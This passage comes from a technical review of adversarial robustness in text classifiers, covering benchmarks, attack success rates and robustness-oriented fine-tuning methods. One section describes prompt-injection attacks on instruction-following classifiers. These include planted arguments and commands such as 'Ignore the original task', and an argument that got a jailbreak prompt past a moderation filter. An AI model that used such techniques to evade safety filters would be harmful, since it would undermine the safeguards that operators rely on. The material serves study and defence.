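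| ALBERT XXLarge | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 67.6 | 63.8 | 49.1 | 45.6 | 39.7 |
| DeBERTa Large | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 74.9 | 57.4 | 47.2 | 45.1 | 52.1 |

DeBERTa has the best AdvGLUE average, but ALBERT does better on synonyms, syntax and distraction. T5 is more than 20 points ahead of every other model on negation and time, yet it ties with BERT for last place on arithmetic, where both score below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of robustness, as ELECTRA has the highest score on ordinary GLUE but the second-lowest on AdvGLUE.

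The figures are best compared down a column, because the columns draw on different tasks. The arithmetic examples all come from MNLI, while the typos come from all five tasks. BERT and RoBERTa are also at a disadvantage, since most of the examples were chosen because they fooled other copies of those two models. Training against attacks does not necessarily even out the differences. One such method, FreeLB, raised RoBERTa's score on negation and time from 37.8 to 66.9 but lowered its score on typos from 57.2 to 53.2.

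Newer models still make many errors on this kind of test. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) prompted recent models with 576 examples from AdvGLUE and about 38,000 from its extension, AdvGLUE++, then averaged each model's accuracy on the two sets.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | 62.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.6 |
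| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 2.6 |

The paper's main results list the commercial models under names such as "GPT-5", but its appendix shows that several are the small, cheap versions, so the largest current models may do better. The scores are not comparable with those from 2021 because the examples differ and the models were not fine-tuned on the tasks. Each score also combines results from every kind of attack, so it cannot show whether a model withstands all of them.

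The score of 2.6% needs a different explanation from the rest, because guessing would score far higher on tasks with two or three labels. Many of the model's outputs may have contained no usable label. Deniz and colleagues argue instead that distillation made the model overconfident and therefore brittle.

### Classifiers that people download

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, studied text classifiers from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Of the 45,688 they found there, the 20 most popular accounted for 86% of downloads. They tested 20 models, chosen partly for popularity and partly for how well their makers had documented the training data.

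They attacked each model with six programs, using 100 texts from each of four sets of film and product reviews. The average attack success rate was 52.70%, and the averages for individual models ranged from 30% to 78%. The choice of dataset made little difference, but the choice of attack mattered:

- TextFooler and PWWS, which both swap synonyms, had the highest success rates.
- HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose edits, and SCPN, which paraphrases sentences, came in between.
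- TextBugger, which mostly makes typos, and a method that generates new text close to the original had the lowest.

The study compares architectures only by how further fine-tuning affected them. Further fine-tuning made BERT-type models easier to attack and ELECTRA models harder to attack, but the study included only two ELECTRA pairs.

The average attack success rate of 52.70% is weak evidence about how a suitable classifier would perform. All 20 models had to label English reviews, but they include a Japanese sentiment classifier, a Spanish harassment detector and one that sorts financial text by topic. Qin and colleagues define success as the share of all altered texts that a model gets wrong, so a model that could not do the task even before the texts were altered would appear to be under successful attack.

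The ranking of attacks may not hold on other datasets either. In the twelve-attack experiments of Asthana and colleagues, TextFooler did much worse on IMDB than on SST-2, succeeding 51% of the time on IMDB. But the success rate of VIPER, which replaces letters with look-alike symbols, rose from 63% on SST-2 to 88% on IMDB. Results also depend on the software used to run the attack. On IMDB, one toolkit's version of TextBugger succeeded 79% of the time and another's 57%.

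The choice of model mattered much less. The attacks' average success rate was 61% against XLNet, 63% against BERT and 66% against RoBERTa. On this evidence, switching between these models would protect an operator much less than knowing which attacks to expect.

### The worst case over several attacks

An attacker who can try several methods needs only one to work, so the relevant measure is worst-case accuracy, the share of texts that a model classifies correctly under every attack in the test.

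Suppose a model survives three attacks on 80%, 70% and 60% of examples, an average of 70%. Out of 100 texts, the attacks break 20, 30 and 40. If the 20 are all among the 30, and the 30 all among the 40, then 60 texts survive everything. If no text falls to more than one attack, 90 texts break and only 10 survive. If the failures are independent, the survivors are 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 33.6%. In general, if a_i is accuracy under attack i,

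1 − Σ (1 − a_i) ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ smallest a_i

where a negative lower limit counts as zero. The three separate accuracies therefore leave a range from 10% to 60%. To find the true figure, the evaluator has to record which texts each attack breaks.

A model can have a good average across attacks and still be very weak against one of them. A model that survives two attacks on every text and a third on only 10% also averages 70%, but its worst-case accuracy is exactly 10%. In practice, on a set of hateful comments called Hatebase, Asthana and colleagues found attack success rates from 13% for a genetic algorithm to 83% for TextFooler. Testing with only the genetic algorithm would have made the classifiers look fairly safe.

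How often different attacks succeed on the same texts also depends on the data. All twelve attacks succeeded on many texts in Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. When attacks overlap this much, worst-case accuracy stays close to the accuracy under the strongest single attack. Each additional attack lowers worst-case accuracy further if it succeeds on different texts.

### New weak points in newer models

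Some recent classifiers take instructions along with the text. Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, receives a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. It can take on a new task without fine-tuning, but its input may contain arguments and commands, which a fine-tuned BERT classifier was never trained to follow.

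*JevAdvBench* tests Jev on 862 questions from tasks businesses might automate, such as sorting support requests and moderating posts. A language model generates altered versions of each question, using Jev's responses to guide further attempts, until an attack succeeds or the query budget runs out. Language models then remove versions whose correct answer has changed. The table gives success rates for some of the attacks on Jev and two open models. The open models received the versions made for Jev, without further search.

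| Attack | Jev | Decider-4B | jevhome-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 24.1% | 9.2% | 12.5% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 3.2% | 10.4% |
| Paraphrase | 8.0% | 5.9% | 13.4% |
| A third party's opinion | 57.5% | 80.6% | 55.7% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% | 96.0% | 63.1% |
| Command to give a wrong answer | 92.0% | 89.7% | 52.8% |
| Extra option that is almost right | 8.3% | 29.8% | 83.9% |

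Classic edits such as typos, synonyms and paraphrases rarely change Jev's answer, but arguments and commands usually do. In one example, a customer asks "How many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?" and the correct category is "limit". These edits left Jev fully confident in "limit", but adding an argument that the question was really about the account balance changed its answer to "balance", with 96% to 97% confidence. Successful arguments took a median of 24 queries, compared with 578 for typos.

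A filter that searches for commands would probably miss such arguments. Excluding the few arguments with command-like keywords raised the success rate slightly, to 77.6%. In a test of software that uses Jev to block harmful requests to a chatbot, adding an argument got a known jailbreak prompt through in all three trials.

Jevhome-E, the third model in the table, has a different main weakness. It turns the text and each option into separate vectors and picks the option closest to the text. It resists commands better than the other two models, probably because it cannot follow instructions, but an option that resembles the right answer usually leads it to a wrong answer. It also answered only 48.5% of the unaltered questions correctly, so its success rates are calculated from fewer questions.

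Across all twelve attacks, the average success rate against Jev was 46.3%, but at least one attack succeeded on 91.5% of the questions Jev had answered correctly. For jevhome-E, the figures were 34.0% and 79.7%. The average therefore greatly understates how vulnerable both models are to an attacker who can choose among methods.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecisionRobust* that classic edits changed the same version of Jev's answer on 36.6% of texts, counting only altered texts for which two other language models still gave the original label. This result is more compatible with *JevAdvBench* than it looks, because it counts a text as broken if any of several attacks worked. In *JevAdvBench*, at least one of the typo, synonym and paraphrase attacks would succeed on between 24% and 41% of questions, depending on how much their successes overlap.

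How often edits succeed also depends heavily on the task. They succeeded on 73.5% of SST-2 film-review sentences but only 3.3% of requests where Jev had to choose a software function. Small edits therefore remain a serious problem for sentiment classification, the task that much of the older research used. An operator who read only the *JevAdvBench* results might wrongly conclude that newer models no longer have this problem.

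Lan and colleagues also tested planted instructions, such as "Ignore the original task", on the same six models. In the figures, an attack counts as successful if any version of it worked.

| Model | Edits, after label checks | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTrust | 12.5% | 64.6% |
| OpenJEV | 12.8% | 86.3% |
| Liquid D1 | 19.5% | 28.7% |
| KEV | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Bosun | 22.5% | 47.9% |
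| Jev | 36.6% | 54.4% |

The two models that resist edits best are also the ones that planted instructions fool most often. Six models are too few to establish a trade-off, and the attack programs developed the edits on Jev, which gave the edits an advantage against that model. But an operator who chose by the edits alone would pick AutoTrust, which planted instructions fool almost three times as often as KEV. Lan and colleagues tested 30 models on a smaller set of examples. Edits had their lowest success rate, 11.4%, against a model that gave the attacker's chosen answer to 55.3% of planted instructions.

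### Observation and proof

This evidence concerns particular models, and a later one could do better. None of these studies tries to prove that no model can withstand every attack, which would require showing that every classifier, however well trained, fails on some permitted alteration.

A proof that no model can withstand every kind of attack would have to require accuracy as well as robustness. A classifier that labels every text negative never changes its answer, so every attack on it fails, but it is right only half the time on a balanced two-label task. Whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust depends on which changes the attacker may make to the text. If some of them change the correct label, such as swapping "superb" for "dreadful", no classifier can keep its answer and be right both before and after the change. If every change preserves the correct label, an accurate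 classifier that withstands them all is logically possible, although that doesn't show that anyone can train one.

Human performance on AdvGLUE is weak evidence that universal robustness is within reach. On the examples that survived the filters, a randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority label 85% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. Agreement was this high partly because an example was kept only if at least four of five annotators agreed, which alone guarantees about 80% agreement. The result confirms that the labels are clear to people, but it does not measure how well people would do against attacks designed to fool them.

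Testing cannot show that a model withstands every attack either. Adding an attack to a test can only lower worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged, so the measured worst-case accuracy is an upper limit on accuracy against all possible attacks. A test of Jev limited to typos, synonyms and paraphrases would have missed the arguments and commands that fool it most often.

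## How fine-tuning keeps or loses robustness

Pretraining gives a model general knowledge of language, but ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to protect it. The training loss depends only on how well the model separates the labels in the training set, which may be small. Suppose "tedious" appears in many of the negative reviews and "wearisome" in none. The loss falls as the classifier relies more on "tedious" and does not rise if the classifier stops treating the two words alike. Swapping one for the other may then change the predicted label, even if the pretrained model treated them as near-synonyms. Researchers call this loss of earlier knowledge catastrophic forgetting.

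Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, use a simple model to explain how narrow cues can give high accuracy and little robustness. Each input has one reliable feature and d weak ones. If the label y is +1 or −1, each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99% of the time if

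η ≥ 2.33 / √d

With 10,000 weak features, η need only be 0.023. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.047, about a twentieth of its standard deviation, reverses the average and cuts accuracy to 1%. The reliable feature would still have predicted the label after this attack, but the classifier could be accurate on unperturbed inputs without using it.

The paper extends this model to argue that updating more weights lets a classifier use even weaker features. This extension is mistaken because the updated features are not new, independent evidence. With full fine-tuning, counting them as such only doubles every weight, which cannot change any label. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether partial updates help.

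### Fine-tuning a published classifier again

Many developers fine-tune somebody else's classifier rather than a pretrained model. Qin and colleagues identified a parent model for about 65% of the text classifiers on Hugging Face, and one DistilBERT sentiment model was the parent of 137 others. When they attacked ten pairs of parent and child models with six programs, the attack success rate was on average 12.60 percentage points higher on the children than on their parents. It was an average of 16.84 points higher on the children in the eight BERT-type pairs, but lower in the two ELECTRA pairs. If the two reported averages are consistent, the ELECTRA children's rates were lower by an average of about 4 points.

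Weaknesses also carried over from parent to child. Of the texts that fooled a parent, 71.3% also fooled its child according to the paper's introduction, and 78.57% according to its results section. An attacker could therefore download the parent, search for adversarial examples on it, and use them on the child without any trial queries. However, the attacks fooled the children on 58.24% of texts overall, whether or not the texts had fooled the parent, so inherited weaknesses explain only part of the overlap.

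The rise in attack success may be due more to a change of task than to lost robustness, because every child model had to label English reviews, whatever its own task was. The two largest rises, each more than 30 points, came from a pair whose child detects harassment in Spanish and a pair in which a financial sentiment classifier became a classifier of environmental, social and governance topics.

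Qin and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA benefits from its pretraining task of spotting replaced tokens, which resembles detecting an attack. But ELECTRA did poorly on AdvGLUE, so the task does not seem to give it general protection.

### Adding an intermediate dataset

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) more directly tested the effect of an extra round of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned ten models on 600 examples of a target task, either straight away or after one pass over 12,000 examples of a related task. The tasks were detecting hate speech, political bias and gender bias. The table gives some of the results as percentages, with attack success averaged over TextFooler and A2T.

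| Model and target task | Clean accuracy, direct | Clean accuracy, extra dataset | Attack success, direct | Attack success, extra dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender bias | 76.8 | 77.8 | 43.6 | 55.8 |
| GPT-2, gender bias | 76.3 | 79.1 | 39.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-2 Large, gender bias | 78.0 | 78.9 | 46.0 | 45.6 |
| RoBERTa Large, political bias | 70.8 | 71.7 | 35.5 | 47.4 |
| Phi-2, political bias | 74.5 | 72.1 | 59.1 | 51.3 |

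The extra dataset raised clean accuracy in 20 of the 30 combinations of model and target task, and raised attack success in 25. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would often have kept the extra dataset and ended up with a classifier that was easier to attack. For BERT on gender bias, clean accuracy rose by one point while after-attack accuracy fell from 43.3% to 34.4%.

Turbal and colleagues conclude that larger models are less affected by this. The averages mostly support that conclusion, but RoBERTa Large had the study's largest relative rise, 33.5%, on political bias. Results were mixed for the three largest models, which the group fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them.

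Extra data can still help, as it did for BERT on the PAWS paraphrase test, but a related topic alone is a poor reason to add a dataset.

### How long to train

The most detailed measurements of robustness during fine-tuning come from image models, so they can only suggest what happens with text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier pretrained on 14 million pictures and often tested it against an attack that could change each colour value of a pixel by at most one step out of 255. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training, while clean accuracy rose somewhat.

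Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) studied distribution shift in image models in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. They tracked effective robustness, which is accuracy on unfamiliar data beyond what accuracy on familiar data predicts. In pretrained models, effective robustness rose during fine-tuning, peaked and then shrank, reaching zero on one of the ImageNet test sets but not on two others. Models that started from random weights never had much of it. The peak was higher when the pretraining data was larger or more varied, or when the fine-tuning examples were harder.

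A model can lose effective robustness while becoming more accurate on unfamiliar data. Suppose, as before, that ordinary models with 80% accuracy on familiar data score 66.7% on unfamiliar data, and those with 90% score 81.8%. If a model improves from 80% to 90% on familiar data and from 72% to 81.8% on unfamiliar data, it gains almost 10 points on unfamiliar data but loses all 5.3 points of its effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues found that both accuracies kept rising as effective robustness disappeared. They tried several ways to keep it to the end of training, but none combined high effective robustness with high accuracy.

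Stopping early is a reasonable defence against attacks but not against distribution shift. The best stopping point for text models is uncertain, even when the only concern is attacks. Tu and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning made BERT less dependent on word overlap, so a very short run may leave a text classifier relying on a crude shortcut. To look for a good stopping point, a developer can save the model at intervals and attack each saved version, which takes far less compute than training several models.

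### Which weights to update

If changing the pretrained weights destroys useful features, changing fewer weights might help. Li and colleagues compared seven ways of updating their image model. For each, they plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under attack throughout training and measured the area under the Pareto frontier, where a larger area means a better balance between the two. CIFAR-10 has ten easily distinguished classes, and CUB-200 has 200 bird species.

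| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | classification head only | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| BitFit | the constants added within each layer | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| LoRA | small matrices added to attention | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Compacter | small compressed layers inserted into the network | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

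The paper recommends BitFit for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones. But BitFit came first or a close second on all five datasets, so it looks like the safer choice when a task's complexity is unknown. Linear probing did badly even though it leaves every pretrained feature intact, because those features did not fit the new task well enough.

The ranking changes under distribution shift. When the group trained models on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested them on others, full fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy (73%) and linear probing the lowest (61%). The other methods differed little. Freezing weights to resist attacks may therefore not help on unfamiliar data.

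For text, *ROSE* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) selects which weights to update at every training step. One version runs each text through the model twice with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time. It then freezes the weights that contribute most to the difference between the two outputs. A second freezes weights whose current gradient differs greatly from its recent average, since that gradient may reflect a quirk of the latest batch. A third combines the two. The table gives averages over four tasks for RoBERTa.

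| Fine-tuning method | GLUE, Base | AdvGLUE, Base | GLUE, Large | AdvGLUE, Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2 | 24.8 | 92.2 | 55.4 |
| Child-Tuning | 88.4 | 22.6 | 92.0 | 53.7 |
| ROSE, combined | 88.9 | 41.1 | 91.9 | 64.3 |

ROSE raised accuracy on adversarial examples by 16 points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger, and lowered it on ordinary examples by about a quarter of a point. On SST-2, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 24.05% to 39.36% on adversarial examples and stayed at about 94% on ordinary ones. Like ROSE, Child-Tuning updates only some of the weights, but it picks those that matter most to the task, and it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures. The benefit therefore seems to depend on which weights stay frozen, not just on how many.

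However, Jiang and colleagues did not run attack programs against their own models, because such programs produce many texts with doubtful labels. It is therefore unknown how well ROSE would withstand a direct attack.

### Keeping the pretrained model as a reference

Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT) updates all of a model's weights while comparing the model with a frozen copy of its pretrained version. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* introduced it for adversarial training, which uses texts altered to mislead the model as much as possible. The paper found that a model's weights moved further from their pretrained values as this training went on and as it put more emphasis on robustness.

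Let S be the vector that the model being tuned computes for a text, T the frozen model's vector for the same text, and Y the label. RIFT tries to make S informative about both Y and T. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it splits into two parts:

I(S; Y, T) = I(S; Y) + I(S; T | Y)

The first part is the usual goal of predicting the label. The second asks how much S reveals about T among texts that share a label. Neither can be computed exactly, so RIFT minimises a substitute:

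loss = −log q(y | x) + β · KL(q(· | x) ‖ q(· | x̂)) + α · L_info

Here q gives the label probabilities for a text x, and x̂ is the permitted alteration of x that changes those probabilities most. KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, so the middle term penalises the model for answering differently after the alteration. The last term, leaving out a constant, is

L_info = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp f(ŝ_i, t_i) / Σ_j exp f(ŝ_i, t_j) ]

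For each of N texts with the same label, the model being tuned computes a vector ŝ from an altered version, and the frozen model computes a vector t from the original. The score f measures the similarity between vectors, and the loss is low when each ŝ is closest to the t from the same text. Since all N texts share a label, the label does not help match ŝ to t, so the model being tuned has to retain other information about each text.

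Mixing texts with different labels in this test would push all the texts apart, while the classification loss rewards grouping them by label. The version with mixed labels lowered accuracy under attack by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

The weight α determines how strongly RIFT holds on to the pretrained features. These are the results for BERT on IMDB, in percent, under two attacks that swap synonyms:

| α | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under genetic attack | Accuracy under PWWS |
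|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 68.3 |
| 0.05 | 78.4 | 76.5 | 69.2 |
| 0.1 | 78.3 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| 0.3 | 78.3 | 76.2 | 69.5 |

A moderate α improves accuracy under attack by about 2 points without reducing clean accuracy, as one would expect if forgetting harms robustness. But this effect is small compared with that of the adversarial training itself. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 38.1% and 40.7% under the same attacks, so most of the improvement is already present at α = 0. Clean accuracy at α = 0 is 78%, far below the 90% or more that BERT normally reaches on IMDB, and RIFT recovers almost none of that loss.

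Simpler ways of keeping the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one were less reliable. Penalising the distance between the old and new weights lowered BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack to 73.9%, while randomly resetting some weights to their pretrained values raised it to 75.4%. Two models can have similar weights and still behave differently, which may be why comparing their outputs worked better.

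### Corrupting the training text

A developer can also add typos, deletions or swapped words to the training texts while keeping their labels. This takes less computation than searching for the most harmful alteration of each text. The main choice the developer has to make is how heavily to corrupt the texts.

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) fine-tuned a small network that predicts the next number in sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They trained it on sequences with 10% to 90% of the numbers blanked or replaced, then measured how much corruption it could tolerate before accuracy fell to 50%. Without this training, the network tolerated 40% corruption and had an accuracy of 0.999 on clean sequences. Fine-tuning at a 50% corruption rate raised the tolerated level to 90% and barely changed clean accuracy, which was 0.997. Higher rates made both results worse than at 50%.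 A 70% rate gave a smaller gain in tolerance and lowered clean accuracy to 0.922, and a 90% rate lowered clean accuracy to 0.600.

The best corruption rate is probably much lower for text than for number sequences. A number sequence repeats its rule at every step, so half of it can be deleted without hiding the answer, but deleting a single "not" from a review can change the correct label. Garg and Beck found no single best rate when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on corrupted English questions. The gains were clearest for questions about a given passage and smaller for two multiple-choice tests.

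Robustness also depends on the type of corruption used in training. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adversarial training as effective against the types of attack used in training, and the same limit probably applies to random corruption. Training on typos, for example, is unlikely to teach a classifier to treat synonyms alike.

### Fine-tuned classifiers against simpler methods

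A fine-tuned model can be highly accurate on clean text but do very badly on text with typos. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Kim and Lee, 2026) compared two detectors of Korean essays written by language models. One was a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, and the other was KoLingProbe, which computes 47 linguistic features, such as spacing habits and levels of politeness, and feeds them into simple regression models. XLM-RoBERTa was more accurate on clean essays, but its accuracy fell to near chance once the typo rate passed 3%. KoLingProbe's accuracy declined gradually and overtook XLM-RoBERTa's at a typo rate of about 4%.

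The test added typos only to the machine-written essays, which is a realistic way to evade a detector but may exaggerate the effect of ordinary typing errors. If human essays in the training data contained more mistakes, XLM-RoBERTa could have learned to treat mistakes as a sign of a human author. The comparison also does not show that fine-tuning caused the weakness, because the two detectors differ in every other respect. KoLingProbe's features do not fully explain its robustness, since a single regression on the same 47 features was far more fragile. KoLingProbe instead uses five separate models, one for each level of language, and a sixth that combines their outputs.

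Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026), in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, held more things constant. They sorted prompts into mathematics, code and general text, using features from a frozen language model. They either trained a small classification head on these features or used VecStat, which needs no gradient training. VecStat stores the average features of each class and picks the class whose average is most similar to the new prompt's features. They tested both methods on mathematics problems that GPT-4o had rewritten to look like coding tasks, with increasing disguise. The table shows the percentage that each method still recognised as mathematics.

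| Method and language model | Original problems | Light disguise | Medium disguise | Heavy disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head, Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 12.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| VecStat, Qwen3-8B | 94.2 | 78.6 | 54.8 | 0.2 |
| Trained head, Qwen3-32B | 86.9 | 11.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| VecStat, Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 64.9 | 30.3 | 0.0 |

The language model's weights never changed, so forgetting cannot explain the trained head's failures. The head probably learned that coding vocabulary was enough to separate the classes, and the disguise added that vocabulary. Freezing the pretrained model protects its features but does not stop a new head from relying on a narrow set of them. A different trained head, which reads only the last token, did better on light disguise with the larger model, at 61.6%, but scored 0.9% on medium disguise.

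Another training-free method, NormStat, which uses only the overall size of the features, looks even more robust, with 80.7% on medium disguise for the larger model, but part of this score may come from a tendency to answer "mathematics". Every disguised prompt was a mathematics problem, and NormStat recognised just 24.6% of the coding problems in one test set.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned all of RoBERTa on the same labelled prompts. It scored 100% on new problems from the same source as its mathematics training examples but only 42.3% on problems from another collection, with large variation between runs. Training did help on a harder task, sorting mathematics problems into seven subfields, where RoBERTa averaged 77.2% and the trained head on Qwen3-32B 78.7%, compared with 56.7% for VecStat. VecStat is therefore worth trying first for a coarse split such as mathematics against code,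 while finer categories need a trained classifier and a test on reworded prompts before release.

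## Training against attacks and what it costs in accuracy

How much clean accuracy a model loses when trained for robustness varies widely between training methods. BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB was well below its usual level when trained with RIFT, while some other methods leave clean accuracy unchanged or raise it slightly. Most of these methods are forms of adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered inputs. Whether the loss can be avoided depends partly on the data and partly on the method.

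### Data on which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe data on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The data have the same structure as the model Li and colleagues used to explain fine-tuning. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature, and many weak features drawn from normal distributions with mean ηy, whose average is almost always right. In Tsipras and colleagues' data, the strong feature agrees with the label only with probability p.

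An attacker who shifts every feature by 2η makes the weak ones look just as they would for the opposite label but cannot disguise the strong one. If a classifier's clean accuracy is 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% allows a robust accuracy of at most 19%. In about 5% of clean examples, the strong feature and the weak ones point to different labels, and the weak features are nearly always right. A classifier that is wrong on only 1% of examples can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. An attack makes the weak features point to the wrong label, so they conflict with the strong feature whenever it is right, which is in about 95% of examples. The classifier cannot tell these conflicts from the clean ones, so it still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, which limits its robust accuracy to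 0.95 × 1/5 = 19%.

Lowering clean accuracy slightly, to 96%, raises the limit on accuracy under attack to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. The conflict comes from the data distribution, so more training data would not remove it.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training made image classifiers more accurate on unaltered images when there were few training examples, most clearly for handwritten digits, and less accurate when there were many. The altered images seem to act as useful extra data until the classifier has enough real examples.

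### A loss function with a dial

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for a permitted alteration to flip the answer. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

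loss = L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the output for the original input, x′ is a permitted alteration of that input, and L measures how far apart its two arguments are. The first term rewards the right answer, and the second penalises the largest change in output that an alteration can cause. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the second term as a KL divergence between the label probabilities for the two inputs. This is close to the middle term of RIFT's loss. The second term does not use the label y, so a developer can also compute it on unlabelled data.

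The weight 1/λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. Zhang and colleagues varied it on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes). The figures are percentages.

| 1/λ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

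On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Raising it further to 5 adds only 6 points under attack and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range. The clean accuracy lost per point of robustness gained therefore depends on the task and on how robust the classifier already is.

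### Classes that are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent in realistic data. They call a dataset r-separated if any two examples with different labels are at least 2r apart. For such data, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible example is perfectly accurate, and no alteration smaller than r can change its prediction. This is because an altered input is less than r from its original, and so less than r from the correct class. Every other class is at least 2r from the original, and so more than r from the altered input, which means the correct class is still the nearest.

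They then measured the distances in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks in the research literature usually change each value by at most 0.031, so a separation of about 0.062 would be enough. The data of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and normal distributions have no upper or lower limit, so examples with different labels can be arbitrarily close together.

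The proof shows that a good classifier exists but gives no way to train one, because nobody has every possible example of each class. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5% and raised accuracy under attack from zero to 43.5%. The same network withstood the attack on about 93% of the training images, so much of the problem was a failure to generalise. Dropout helped in some cases. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it raised a TRADES model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. At least part of the observed trade-off therefore comes from the training methods.

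### What carries over to text

For word swaps, separation means that no altered text can come from two originals with different labels. Suppose the attacker may replace both "excellent" and "passable" with "fine". "The acting is fine" could then come from a positive review or a negative one, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong for one of them. Stricter synonym lists make such overlaps rarer, but real attack programs are often not strict. In the ratings that Asthana and colleagues collected, only about half of the altered sentiment texts kept their original label.

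Measuring distances between reviews, as Yang and colleagues did between images, would reveal little about whether reviews with different labels overlap. Two long reviews with different labels almost never differ by just a few words, so nearly any collection of long reviews would look well separated, even if overlaps existed among reviews that nobody collected.

The model of Tsipras and colleagues fits text in one respect, since reviews contain many weak cues in their choice of words, and an attacker can change those easily. But it severely limits robust accuracy only if the reliable evidence is noticeably worse than the weak cues combined. If the reliable evidence matches the label 99% of the time (p = 0.99), a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of up to 99%. If word swaps preserve the meaning and the meaning almost always determines the label, the theorem allows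 a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

### Training on swapped words

Adversarial training on text is slow because each altered text requires a search, often with the help of other neural networks that compete with the classifier for memory. A2T, the attack that Yoo and Qi designed for speed, makes it more practical. Their training procedure has these steps:

1. Fine-tune the model for one pass over the ordinary training set.
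2. Shuffle the training set and attack its texts one by one, skipping those on which the attack fails, until the successful alterations number 20% of the training set.
3. Add the altered texts, with their original labels, to the full training set.
4. Train for one pass, giving equal weight to the loss on original and altered texts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 twice more, attacking the current version of the model each time.

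The variant A2T-MLM replaces words with ones that BERT predicts for the position, rather than with synonyms. The table shows results averaged over three runs on MR (film-review sentences), Yelp reviews and SNLI (inference). The last four columns are attack success rates, and all figures are percentages.

| Model and dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, A2T | Clean, A2T-MLM | A2T attack, ordinary | A2T attack, A2T-trained | TextFooler, ordinary | TextFooler, A2T-trained |
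|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | 85.4 | 85.6 | 83.8 | 20.9 | 13.2 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
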